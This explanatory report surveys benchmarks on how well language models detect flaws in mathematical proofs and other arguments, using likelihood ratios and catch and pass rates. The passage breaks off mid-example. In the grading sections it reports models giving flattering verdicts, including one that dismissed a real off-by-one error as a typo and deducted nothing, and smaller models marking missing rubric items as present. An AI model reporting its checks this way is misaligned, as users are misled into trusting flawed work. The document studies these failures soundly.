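# How reliably language models detect flaws in mathematical proofs compared with other arguments

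## What a no-flaw report says and how its worth is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests. People increasingly use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to check reasoning. A mathematician pastes in a proof, an author uploads a manuscript before submitting it, or a programmer asks whether a function works. Journals are starting to use them too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) describes a partnership that adds assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, to the submission process of economics journals. AI developers also have a use for automatic checking, because they train new models partly on verdicts about the models' own attempts, and human experts cannot read every attempt, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hard2Verify*.

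A language model used to look for flaws in arguments is a *checker*; researchers also call it a verifier, judge, grader or critic. A *no-flaw report* is a checker's statement that it looked for flaws and found none that matters. Such a report is strong evidence that an argument is sound if the checker would almost never write one about a flawed argument, but it is worthless, however confident its tone, if the checker would write much the same thing either way. You can't tell which is the case from the report alone, so someone has to test the checker on many arguments already known to be sound or flawed and count how often it gives a no-flaw report on each kind.

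### Proofs, steps and objections

This counting is easiest for mathematical proofs, because experts can usually settle whether a proof works. Most proofs are natural-language proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose that leads from assumptions to a claim. A formal proof is written in a computer language that lets a program check every inference. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a collection of university-level proofs with expert verdicts, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that natural-language proofs lack this guarantee and need someone to go through the reasoning.

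That reader works step by step, and a step has no natural boundary. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, first split solutions at blank lines. Some of the resulting steps were fragments without a complete thought, and others were paragraphs with several inferences, so the researchers had a language model redo the breaks. A rate "per step" therefore depends a little on how someone divided the text. Under the *ProcessBench* guidelines, a step is bad if it contains a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification, so a true step can still count as an error. Under the rules of Pandit and colleagues, "X follows from Y" earns no credit if the solution never properly established Y.

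A proof guarantees its conclusion only if every step is valid, so Pandit and colleagues fail a solution if any step is wrong, and they also mark down every later step that relies on the mistake. The theorem may still be true, but the solution doesn't prove it. Kong and colleagues are more lenient about slips. They separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall reasoning, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, which a small correction can fix. They also ask their experts to read past the first mistake, because a model's proof often contains a trivial slip some lines before the fatal error.

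Most arguments outside mathematics are instead defeasible, meaning that the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but could be true even if the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* takes an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a judge may find that an agreement meets the standard definition of a contract and then learn of circumstances that defeat the claim. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock called deductive reasons "conclusive" and other reasons "prima facie", meaning that they create a presumption which something else may overturn. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to deny the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in a particular case. For example, a wall that looks red is probably red,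 unless a red lamp is shining on it.

An objection can also weaken an argument without defeating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Jonathan Dancy with the notion of an attenuator, a fact that weakens a reason without removing it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. One text in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which voters may tick as many candidates as they like, partly because it spares voters from strategic thinking. The critique is that a voter who likes A and B and hates C may do better to tick A alone, if C has no chance and B might beat A. This objection is correct, but it only removes one of approval voting's advantages. Four raters scored the critique from 0 to 1. All of them put its correctness at 0.96 or higher, and none put its overall force as a critique above 0.35.

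A no-flaw report means something different for a proof than for a defeasible argument. For a proof, it means that every step follows, and everything needed to check this is on the page or in established mathematics. A defeasible argument may fail because of a fact that the text never mentions. Almost every such argument is also open to some fair objection, so a no-flaw report can only mean that no objection was strong enough to count as a flaw, and someone has to decide beforehand how strong that is.

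### Counting a checker's mistakes

These measures apply once every argument in a test has been classed as sound or flawed. A *miss* is a flawed argument that the checker accepts. A *false alarm* is a sound argument that it reports as flawed, or a sound step that it marks as wrong, even in a proof that deserves rejection. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed arguments that the checker flags, and the *pass rate* is the share of sound arguments that it accepts. The *precision of flags* is the share of reported flaws that experts confirm as real. The *base rate* is the share of sound arguments in the pool before any checking.

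Researchers measure all of these, but the names conflict because research groups disagree about which of the two classes to call "positive" in the statistical sense.

| Term | Name if sound arguments are "positive" | Name if errors are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | true negative rate, specificity | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| Pass rate | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall | true negative rate, specificity |
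| Miss | false positive | false negative |
| False alarm | false negative | false positive |
| Precision of flags | negative predictive value | precision, positive predictive value |

Pandit and colleagues and Kong and colleagues treat sound work as positive. Most studies of published papers treat flaws as positive, including *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) and *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). Readers are most likely to misunderstand the term "false positive". In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents, it means bad work that was accepted, so a high rate suggests the checker is too lenient. (Part of Kong and colleagues' collection is also called VerifierBench, but is unrelated.) In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), it means a reported error that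 matches no known one, so a high rate suggests the checker is too strict.

Studies of published papers usually measure recall as a share of errors, whereas the catch rate is a share of arguments. If a paper contains three errors and a checker has an independent 60% chance of finding each, it will flag at least one about 94% of the time. A checker that comments on everything may hardly ever give a no-flaw report. The one that Bianchi and colleagues built found at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers.

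Many papers also fold the two rates into one score. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of pass rate and catch rate. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which drops sharply when either rate is low. Zheng and colleagues call this harmonic mean simply "F1", although F1 normally combines precision with recall. A reader who has both scores can get the two rates back. If A is the balanced accuracy and H the balanced F1, the rates are

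A + √(A(A − H)) and A − √(A(A − H)).

For example, scores of 85 and 84.7 come from rates of about 90% and 80%. The formula gives the same scores whichever rate is the pass rate, so the reader needs other information to tell them apart, such as a remark that the model accepted too much.

### From the two rates to a degree of confidence

Medicine has long faced this problem. A doctor who receives a test result wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill, but the test's developers have measured how often ill and healthy people get that result. Bayes' theorem, which *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) dates to 1763, connects the two.

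Write b for the base rate, p for the pass rate and c for the catch rate. Out of all arguments in the pool, a share b × p are sound and receive a no-flaw report. A share (1 − b) × (1 − c) are flawed and receive one anyway. The probability that an argument with a no-flaw report is sound is the first share divided by the total:

P(sound, given a no-flaw report) = b × p / [b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

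*Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, an article on diagnosis, writes out the same formula with "ill" in the place of "sound". The probability that the argument is flawed has the same denominator, with (1 − b) × (1 − c) on top. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator and leaves a simpler rule about odds:

odds after the report = [b / (1 − b)] × [p / (1 − c)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the no-flaw report, which is the pass rate divided by (1 minus the catch rate). The report multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by this ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines the ratio as the probability of a result in patients with the disorder divided by its probability in patients without it.

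A hypothetical checker with a catch rate of 80% and a pass rate of 90% has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If half of 1,000 arguments are sound, it accepts 450 of the 500 sound ones and misses the flaws in 100 of the 500 flawed ones, so 450 of its 550 no-flaw reports are right. A no-flaw report therefore raises confidence that an argument is sound from 50% to about 82%. If only 100 of the 1,000 arguments are sound, a checker with the same catch and pass rates accepts 90 of them and misses the flaws in 180 of the 900 flawed ones. Only 90 of its 270 no-flaw reports are then right, so a report raises confidence from 10% to about 33%.

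Improving the catch rate can raise the likelihood ratio much more than improving the pass rate. Raising the invented checker's catch rate from 80% to 90% doubles the ratio from 4.5 to 9, while raising its pass rate from 90% to 100% only brings the ratio to 5. Because the pass rate can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − c), where c is the catch rate. This gives an upper limit even for studies that measured only a catch rate. If that rate is 80%, the ratio is at most 5, whatever the pass rate.

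The precision of flags, by contrast, depends on the share of arguments that are flawed. If each rejection counts as one flag, the invented checker is right in 400 of 450 flags (89%) when half the arguments are sound, and in 720 of 730 (99%) when one in ten is sound. High precision may just reflect a large share of flawed arguments. It is a poor measure of how many flaws the checker misses, and a reader also needs the base rate to calculate a pass rate from precision and catch rate.

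The base rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. The guide for clinicians gives the rate of the most common kind of glaucoma as about 2.5% among south Indians over 40. No one keeps such records for arguments, and the people who build a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) often choose its proportions of sound and flawed arguments. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. In practice, the share of sound solutions can be much lower than half. Of 72 olympiad-level solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, Pandit and colleagues' annotators found 4 correct throughout. A solution from that set would have about a 21% chance of being sound after a no-flaw report with a ratio of 4.5.

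Sources disagree about whether a likelihood ratio measured in one setting holds in another. The guide for clinicians says that prevalence does not affect sensitivity and specificity. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that likelihood ratios shift with the setting, with earlier tests and with the patient's age and sex. For checkers, the warning matters more. The base rate drops out of the formula, but the catch rate depends on which flaws are present, and all three checkers that Pandit and colleagues compared spotted a weaker model's errors more easily than those of stronger models. Earlier tests matter too, because a second no-flaw report multiplies the odds by the full 4.5 again only if the checker's second reading misses flaws independently of its first, which is unlikely when the same model rereads the same text.

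### Two useless checkers

A checker that accepts everything has a pass rate of 100%, a catch rate of zero and a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reports give readers no reason to change their estimate of whether an argument is sound. If a checker instead flags everything, its catch rate is 100%, but its pass rate is zero and it never gives a no-flaw report.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can make either checker look excellent. If nine in ten arguments in a pool are sound, the checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate. If nine in ten are flawed, the checker that flags everything is 90% accurate. The hypothetical checker from the last section is only 81% accurate on the mostly flawed pool, even though it is the only one of the three whose verdicts carry any information.

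Balanced scores show that both checkers are useless, giving each a balanced accuracy of 50, the same as a coin toss, and a balanced F1 of zero. VerifierBench, the benchmark for checking programs, adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. But a balanced score can still hide the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report, which is what its reader most needs. A checker with a pass rate of 90% and a catch rate of 80% has the same balanced accuracy as one with the rates swapped, but the first has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and the second has one of 8.

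Pandit and colleagues found that less capable models tend to accept nearly every step. The opposite habit, flagging nearly everything, scores well on any test where every item contains an error. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a "detection accuracy" for papers with verified mistakes, but this is a catch rate and doesn't measure how the tool handles sound papers. Flagging everything works less well when the checker must name the actual mistake, though a longer list of complaints is still more likely to include it. In Litvak's comparison of reviewing tools, the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, and he did not measure how many of those comments were wrong.

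### Right verdict, wrong reason

A checker can reject a flawed proof because of a step that is valid. Its verdict is then correct, but its localisation, meaning its account of where and why the argument fails, is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticise research on supervising AI systems for focusing mostly on whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision and far less on whether they find the real problem.

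Benchmarks differ in how much a checker must get right. Zheng and colleagues require it to identify the earliest faulty step by number. Pandit and colleagues set three tasks: judge every step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. Judging the whole solution is the most lenient task, because a checker can reject a sound step, accept a faulty one, and still agree with the experts that the solution fails. Kong and colleagues publish one set of scores for the verdict alone and a lower set that also requires the checker's reasons to match the experts'.

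A model can identify the right faulty step and still fail to correct it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that picked out the same faulty step as the human annotators in a puzzle about handshakes, but then changed the answer to 22 when the correct answer was 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the model also supplied a correction that led to a valid solution.

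The verdict rates are the right ones to use for a bare no-flaw report, because a flawed proof that the checker rejected for a bad reason did not receive a no-flaw report. The stricter rates matter when the author responds to a rejection, because an author who gets a spurious complaint will answer it or "fix" a step that was already correct, leaving the real flaw in place.

### Planted errors and natural ones

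To measure a catch rate, researchers need arguments with flaws whose locations they know. They can plant the flaws themselves or collect natural ones, which an author or a model made without being asked to.

Planting errors in papers takes little effort, and the answers are known in advance. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and Bianchi and colleagues put 90 into copies of five papers that members of their team had co-written. Planted errors may not resemble real ones, however. Litvak's first batch was so obvious that the models caught practically all of it, and he got harder cases only by deleting material, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. He says he does not know whether his errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each type is there. The original papers also had faults of their own, so false alarms can't be counted unless someone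 checks the models' other complaints by hand. Bianchi and colleagues did that checking on a separate set of unaltered papers, so they measured precision on natural errors and recall on planted ones.

Pandit and colleagues don't plant errors because they think injected errors may differ from the ones models really make. However, someone then has to establish that the natural errors are errors.

### Who decides that an argument is flawed

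Experts judge whether natural-language proofs are correct. Zheng and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level training review each solution and added up to two more if they disagreed. They discarded the solution if no three reviewers reached the same answer, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The remaining labels are reliable, but the benchmark leaves out the cases where experts were unsure, which are probably hard for checkers too. For formal proofs, a machine check determines correctness, provided that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

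Code can be tested by running it. Recchia and colleagues, who assembled test sets from several fields, kept a planted bug only if the program then failed its test cases. Such a failure is firm evidence of a flaw, but passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is sound, since tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

In medicine, the usual standard is an answer key, but answer keys are less reliable than they seem. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 exam questions. One clinician answered all of them, and nine others divided the same questions among themselves. They could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 questions, neither clinician reached the official answer. The key may have been wrong, the question may have been hard, or British and American practice may differ; the researchers marked those questions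 as unreliable. They also had two reviewers judge arguments about surgery sentence by sentence. Both reviewers saw a problem in 598 sentences. Only one did in another 479, which the researchers labelled "ambiguous". For law, they used the majority judgment of three attorneys.

Researchers often rely on authors' own admissions to identify flaws in published papers. Son and colleagues collected errors that authors had acknowledged and that had led to a correction or retraction. An admission is strong evidence of that flaw, but it doesn't show that the rest of the paper is sound. Son and colleagues still treat their list as complete, so any other flaw a model reports counts as a false alarm. They reviewed some of these reports with experts and thought it very unlikely that they included real discoveries. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which uses mathematics papers that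 their authors later corrected, is more cautious. It allows that an unmatched report may be a genuine error nobody has noted, and presents its precision as a lower bound. Neither test includes papers certified as sound, so neither gives a pass rate for whole papers.

Philosophy has nothing comparable to any of this. Cooper and colleagues define a *conceptual question* as one with no accessible true answer and no accepted method of settling it, but on which people can still make progress by argument, such as whether humans have free will. In place of a true answer, they use expert ratings of 951 critiques. The scales include how central the attacked point is, how well the attack succeeds, and how much of the critique is correct. Raters who differed widely discussed the case and could add a revised score. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the critiques, and the team acknowledges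 that some subjectivity remains. A catch rate computed from these ratings would measure agreement with a few careful people, and it would depend on how strong the researcher required a critique to be to count.

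## Competition proofs checked step by step

Mathematics competitions are a good source of tests for proof checkers because the problems are hard and the organisers publish solutions that experts can compare with a new proof. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues chose 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for school students and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Almost half came from IMO shortlists, the candidate problems from which the organisers pick. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per problem without web search or other tools. The researchers dropped solutions with garbled output or with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions.

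Labelling these solutions took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Most had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. An annotator marked each step right or wrong, using the official solution as a reference, and three rounds of review followed. The first reading took 90 minutes per solution on average. If a solution cited a theorem, annotators checked that its conditions held, and if it claimed that a second case was similar to the first, they checked that the argument carried over. A proof that skips a case may contain no false sentence, so annotators marked the final step of such a proof wrong.

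The annotators accepted 1,080 of the 1,860 steps and rejected 780. Based on the percentages that Pandit and colleagues published, 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) were correct from start to finish and 158 were flawed.

### A short proof with a false step

A small invented example shows how differently one checker can do when it judges single steps, judges the whole solution and looks for the first error. Suppose a model has to prove that the product of any four consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 24, and writes:

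1. Let P be the product of the four numbers.
2. At least one of the numbers is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides P.
3. At least one of them is a multiple of 2 and at least one is a multiple of 4, so 2 × 4 = 8 divides P.
4. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, 3 × 8 = 24 divides P.

The claim is true, and 8 does divide P, but step 3 gives a bad reason for it. The multiple of 2 and the multiple of 4 might be the same number. For example, 4 is the only multiple of 2 or 4 among 3, 4 and 5, and their product, 60, is not divisible by 8. A valid reason is that any four consecutive numbers include two even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so the product of those two is divisible by 8. Under the Hard2Verify rules, step 3 is wrong as written, and so is step 4, because it relies on step 3.

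One checker tries a few cases, finds that 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, and accepts all four steps, missing the flaw. Testing examples could not have exposed it, because the conclusion is true.

Another checker rejects only step 2, on the grounds that 3, 4, 5 and 6 include two multiples of 3. That rejection is wrong, because step 2 needs only one multiple of 3. The checker is still right to reject the solution as a whole, because the proof is flawed. But it identifies the wrong step as the first error and judges only one of the four steps correctly. If someone repaired step 3, the checker would reject a sound proof for the same reason.

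### Catch rates separate the checkers

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers, which saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer. Of these, 23 were general language models that had to answer yes or no for each step. A single "no" counted as rejecting the whole solution. For the first-error task, the researchers asked separately for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none.

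The table gives results for nine of the general models as percentages. The "first error" column is the share of flawed solutions for which the checker identified the step containing the first error. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report on a whole solution, calculated from the two whole-solution rates.

| Checker | Pass rate, steps | Catch rate, steps | Pass rate, whole solutions | Catch rate, whole solutions | First error | Likelihood ratio |
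|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 79 | 86 | 94 | 63 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 | 81 | 91 | 53 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 95 | 67 | 81 | 83 | 46 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95 | 62 | 88 | 80 | 49 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 95 | 62 | 90 | 76 | 47 | 3.8 |
| o4-Mini | 98 | 52 | 98 | 70 | 42 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 44 | 98 | 59 | 26 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 | 98 | 20 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 10 | 98 | 16 | 1 | 1.2 |

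All nine models accept most sound steps, but the share of wrong steps they catch ranges from 10% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B reported no flaw in 173 of the 200 solutions, and 41 of those (24%) were sound, hardly better than the 21% base rate. GPT-5 reported no flaw in 46, of which 36 (78%) were sound. That is a large improvement, although the other ten were flawed. GPT-5 was 13.5 times as likely to report no flaw in a sound solution as in a flawed one, but that ratio is based on only ten misses, and five more would have lowered it to 9.

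Most of the models catch a larger share of flawed solutions than of wrong steps. A flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average, because every step that builds on a mistake also counts as wrong, and the checker only has to flag one of them. Rejections therefore look better founded than they are. Pandit and colleagues also compared the first step each model rejected in the step-by-step task with the experts' first error. Their scores imply that GPT-5 located the first error in 107 of the 158 flawed solutions, although it rejected 148. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and located the first error in 81. Some of the mismatches will have been later steps that inherited the mistake, and flagging one of those could still lead an author to the source. Others must have been objections to sound steps or to unrelated ones.

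The wording of the request also affected false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 81% of the sound solutions when it judged every step, but only 52% when the researchers asked it directly for the first error. The small open model gpt-oss-20B fell from 90% to 52%, while GPT-5 fell less, from 86% to 79%. Perhaps asking for the first error implies that there is one, even when the instructions allow the model to answer that there is none.

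Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open ByteDance model that accepted 97% of correct steps and caught 37% of wrong ones, to see what kinds of errors it missed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and covered only one. Both proofs could fail even if the written algebra was correct, because each left out a necessary part of the argument.

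### Why the older benchmark was easier

ProcessBench, the 2024 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, also tests whether checkers can find the first wrong step, and it uses the same balanced F1 score. Checkers that did well on it often did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the best ProcessBench score in Pandit and colleagues' comparison, at 78.3, but scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it found the first error in only 2 of Hard2Verify's 158 flawed solutions.

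One difference is the type of problem. ProcessBench includes school-level exercises alongside olympiad problems, and most of its questions have a short final answer, such as a number. By Pandit and colleagues' count, only 10.3% of its questions are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of their own. A checker that can solve the problem, or has seen the answer in training, can compare that answer with the solution's and look more closely if they differ. The last line of a proof, however, is usually the claim the problem asked for, whether or not the proof is sound.

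The solutions also came from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to see. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which their reviewers could not agree, which probably removed some of the subtlest errors. Because the two benchmarks differ in all these ways, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the fall in scores.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught 22% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. It was further disadvantaged by its training. It is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, and the researchers treat a step as wrong if its score falls below a threshold. Such models learn to estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer. That is a reasonable substitute for correctness in a calculation, but in a proof, a claim can be true and lead to the desired conclusion without being justified.

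### Longer reasoning helped, but more votes did not

Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. When Pandit and colleagues raised this setting from low to high, the balanced F1 for judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% of its starting value.

They also tested whether many quick readings could replace a slow one, by having gpt-oss-20B read each solution repeatedly at the low setting and taking the majority verdict on each step. Groups of up to 16 readings did no better than a single one, and much worse than one reading at the high setting. The researchers suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so extra time on each step helps more than several quick readings. A majority vote also misses any gap that most of the readings miss.

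### When models match human graders

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, came to a much more favourable conclusion about model checkers. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models. The proofs were marked correct or incorrect by 13 judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% after one reading and on 90.8% by majority vote over five readings. The researchers describe this as human-level judging.

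Other models scored much lower. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6% with one reading, and GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%. Only 36% of the test proofs were sound, so a checker that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1.

The published accuracies don't separate misses from false alarms, but they do limit how unreliable GPT-5's no-flaw reports could have been. In the worst case, all of its wrong verdicts after one reading were misses. Its catch rate would then be 83% and the likelihood ratio of its no-flaw report about 6, which would raise the chance that a proof is sound from 36% to 77%. If some of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, the report would raise that chance further.

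For the best checkers, these results are closer to those on Hard2Verify than they first appear. Dekoninck and colleagues asked for one verdict per proof, the easiest of the three Hard2Verify tasks. If GPT-5 kept its Hard2Verify rates for judging whole solutions and 36% of the proofs were sound, it would be right 91% of the time, about its actual score on the Open Proof Corpus. The same calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%, against an actual 85%. GPT-5 looks weaker on Hard2Verify mainly because that benchmark also tests whether it can identify which steps are wrong.

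For weaker checkers, the proofs seem to matter more. At its Hard2Verify rates, GPT-4.1 would be right only 48% of the time on the Open Proof Corpus, compared with the 61% it achieved. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, would be right 76% of the time, compared with 82%. The Open Proof Corpus contains no proofs by GPT-5, about 84% of its problems are at high-school level, and its judges were told not to fail a proof for minor omissions. Hard2Verify draws heavily on IMO shortlists and makes no such allowance. Some unproved claims that the Open Proof Corpus judges would excuse therefore count as errors in Hard2Verify, so some of the gap may come from different definitions of a flaw.

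Human-level accuracy is also a lower standard than it sounds, because human judges make mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues could not ask their judges to spend hours on each problem, and when two judges disagreed, it was mostly because one had overlooked an error. They estimate that a single judge misjudges about 5% of proofs, assuming that judges err independently. The true figure will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because two judges will sometimes miss the same error and agree. The judges also came to rely on a list of possible problems that o4-mini generated for each proof. This could have made their verdicts more like the model's, but their rate of agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly after they began receiving the lists.

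### Models checking their own proofs

People often ask a model to check a proof it has just written. In both datasets, several models were worse at checking their own proofs than those of other models. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% across the whole test set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.4% on its own proofs and 85.4% overall. Of the four models they examined, only Qwen3-235B-A22B did not do worse on its own proofs.

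Pandit and colleagues report separately how often models caught wrong steps and how often they accepted sound ones, which shows more about the direction of the mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the sound steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. So it was more inclined to accept its own steps whether they were right or wrong, as one would expect if the reasoning that produced an error also makes the error look plausible on rereading. GPT-5 was better at checking its own solutions, and it also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch.

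The same researchers also compared the share of steps in each solution that the model had written correctly with the share that it later judged accurately. The second share was higher for nearly every problem, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. However, this comparison is easy to pass. A checker that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, so its two shares are equal. A model does better than that if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones, even if it misses most of its errors.

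### Planted errors and partial marks

Competition graders usually award points for partial progress, so they have to judge how serious each mistake is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each meant to lose a certain number of points under a marking scheme. Both the solutions and the scheme came from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competition problems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Logical gaps were the most common type of error, followed by misapplied theorems.

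The main measure of agreement is the quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement expected by chance. Disagreements are squared, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two experts reached 0.76. None of the 20 models tested reached 0.70 against the experts' grades when given the reference solution and marking scheme. The best ordinary result was 0.69, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode on, after averaging 16 attempts.

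The test covers only 48 solutions to six problems, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be partly luck, but other measures show a wider gap. The experts' grades differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while the averaged DeepSeek grades differed from the experts' by 1.25 points. The test includes models from 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the shortfall isn't confined to the 2025 models in Hard2Verify.

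When models had the marking scheme, most gave too many points. GPT-5 was about one point too generous on average, and GPT-4o, an older model, about three. Ospanov and colleagues describe a solution in which an off-by-one error in the index of a sum made the next step of a proof by induction fail. The experts gave the solution 5 points, while the model gave it 7 on its repeated attempts. In one attempt, the model identified the wrong index but called it "a minor typographical error" and deducted nothing, so a user who saw only the final grade would not learn of the error. The misses by Seed-OSS-36B were different because it didn't mention the gap at all.

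The researchers tried to counter this generosity with a method called MABGrader. It has the model write an argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each argument holds up, and it makes more attempts at the promising grades. The weighted kappa of one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 0.30 to 0.57. In the off-by-one case, however, the model gave full marks to the arguments for both 7 and 5, and the method arrived at 5 only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade.

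Agreement on grades does not measure how many errors a model catches, because a model could spot every planted error and still score poorly by deducting the wrong number of points. Almost all of the solutions contain errors, so the set also provides little evidence of how often models reject correct ones. Using planted errors further limits what the results show. The models' weighted kappa was 0.07 higher on average when Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors than when people did, so a grader's measured ability depends partly on who planted them.

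### Checking without a reference solution

People who ask a model to check a proof usually don't have a reference solution to give it, let alone a marking scheme. When Ospanov and colleagues repeated their test without either, the best weighted kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.53. The direction of the scoring errors often changed too. GPT-5's scores went from about 1 point too high to 0.6 points too low, and those of DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off went from 2.1 points too high to 2.8 too low. Gemini 3 Pro's scores stayed too high.

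This test removed the reference solution and the marking scheme together, so its results don't show that models become much worse at finding flaws without a reference solution. A grader who doesn't know how many points each part of a proof is worth will assign different grades even after finding every error. The planted-error solutions are also edited copies of the reference solution. A checker that has both can look for differences, which would be far less useful for a proof that takes a different approach.

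Dekoninck and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the comparison, adding the official solution and changing nothing else. The models still had to judge only whether each proof was correct. GPT-5's accuracy moved from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8. The largest gain among the eight models was 4.7 points, by a small model, and the researchers found none of the gains significant. Some models' training data may already have included the official solutions, since many of the problems were public before training finished. A reference solution might help more with newly written problems.

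GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts when they had neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that these smaller models often made things up rather than following the reference solution, and that they tended to award most of the points on each line of a marking scheme. A user who gives such a model a list of what a good proof should contain may get back a report that marks every item as present, even if some are missing.

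## University-level proofs: which flaws models miss and which they invent

Proofs in university mathematics rely on theorems that hold only under certain conditions, so a proof whose calculations are all correct can still fail because its writer overlooked a condition. To test checkers on such proofs, Kong and colleagues collected problems from textbooks, a student contest, undergraduate examinations at leading Chinese universities, and doctoral qualifying examinations at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. Several models wrote proofs, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read them in full. The resulting test, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs.

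Eleven models then acted as checkers. They saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution, and had to list any errors they found. An empty list counted as finding no flaw, and a list with at least one substantive issue counted as rejecting the proof. A checker therefore could not accept a proof while pointing out a real but small gap.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

One published example concerns the claim that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve that encloses a given area. The model's proof uses the fact that no tiny change in shape that preserves the area can make the shortest curve shorter. It deduces that such a curve must bend equally everywhere, which makes it a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest curve.

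The experts called this conclusion a fatal error. The proof shows that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, but not that one exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other one is smaller than its own square and so can't be the largest.

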